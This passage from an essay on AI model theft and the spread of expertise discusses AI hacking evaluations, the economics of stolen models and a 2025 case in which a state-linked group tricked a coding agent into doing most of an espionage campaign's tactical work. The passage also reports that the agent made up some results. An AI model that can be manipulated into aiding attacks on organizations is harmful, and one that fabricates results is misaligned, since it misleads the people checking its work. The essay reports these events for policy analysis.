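In the weapons cases, expertise belonged to people. AI systems can now do some expert work themselves, and hacking is a well-documented example. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the SQLite database software in July 2025. Attackers already knew about the flaw, but developers fixed it before anyone used it. They also cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in which models attacked a simulated company network. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model from 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65, and no public model finished the whole attack.

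Skill at designing AI experiments is harder to test, because it may take months to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing. But if a model had this skill, anyone with a copy of it would have the judgment that makes a departing researcher valuable.

Stealing such a model would be a bit like recruiting a research staff. The thief could run many copies at once without having to pay salaries, obtain visas or win anyone's loyalty. But the copies and the experiments they propose all need chips, so a thief with few chips could run few of either. The model might also lack knowledge its developer had gained from private experiments, unless the developer had trained it on the results.

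A stolen model would also fall behind. If models kept improving at the rate in the British hacking tests, then six months after a theft the owner's newest model would complete about

6^(6/18) ≈ 1.8

times as many steps of an attack as the stolen one.

A rival can also use a model's skills without stealing the model. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked the company's coding agent into helping with an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, though it also made up some results, so people had to check them. The group used ordinary accounts, which a company can close once it notices them, whereas it can't switch off a stolen copy of a model.

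These differences most weaken the lesson that tacit knowledge spreads mainly through years of work alongside experts, because some of that skill can now spread through copies of a model file. They also weaken the lesson about absorptive capacity. A country with enough chips but too few programmers might fill some of the gaps with copies of a model. It would still need managers who could set sensible goals and notice when the work was going badly, and Libya lacked such managers. Travel bans, visa rules and vetting will also protect a smaller share of the expertise if models take over more of the research.

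The lesson about the slowest input holds up better, because copies of a model can't replace the chips they run on. A model might help engineers work out how to polish the mirrors for an EUV machine, but they would still need a factory that could do it.
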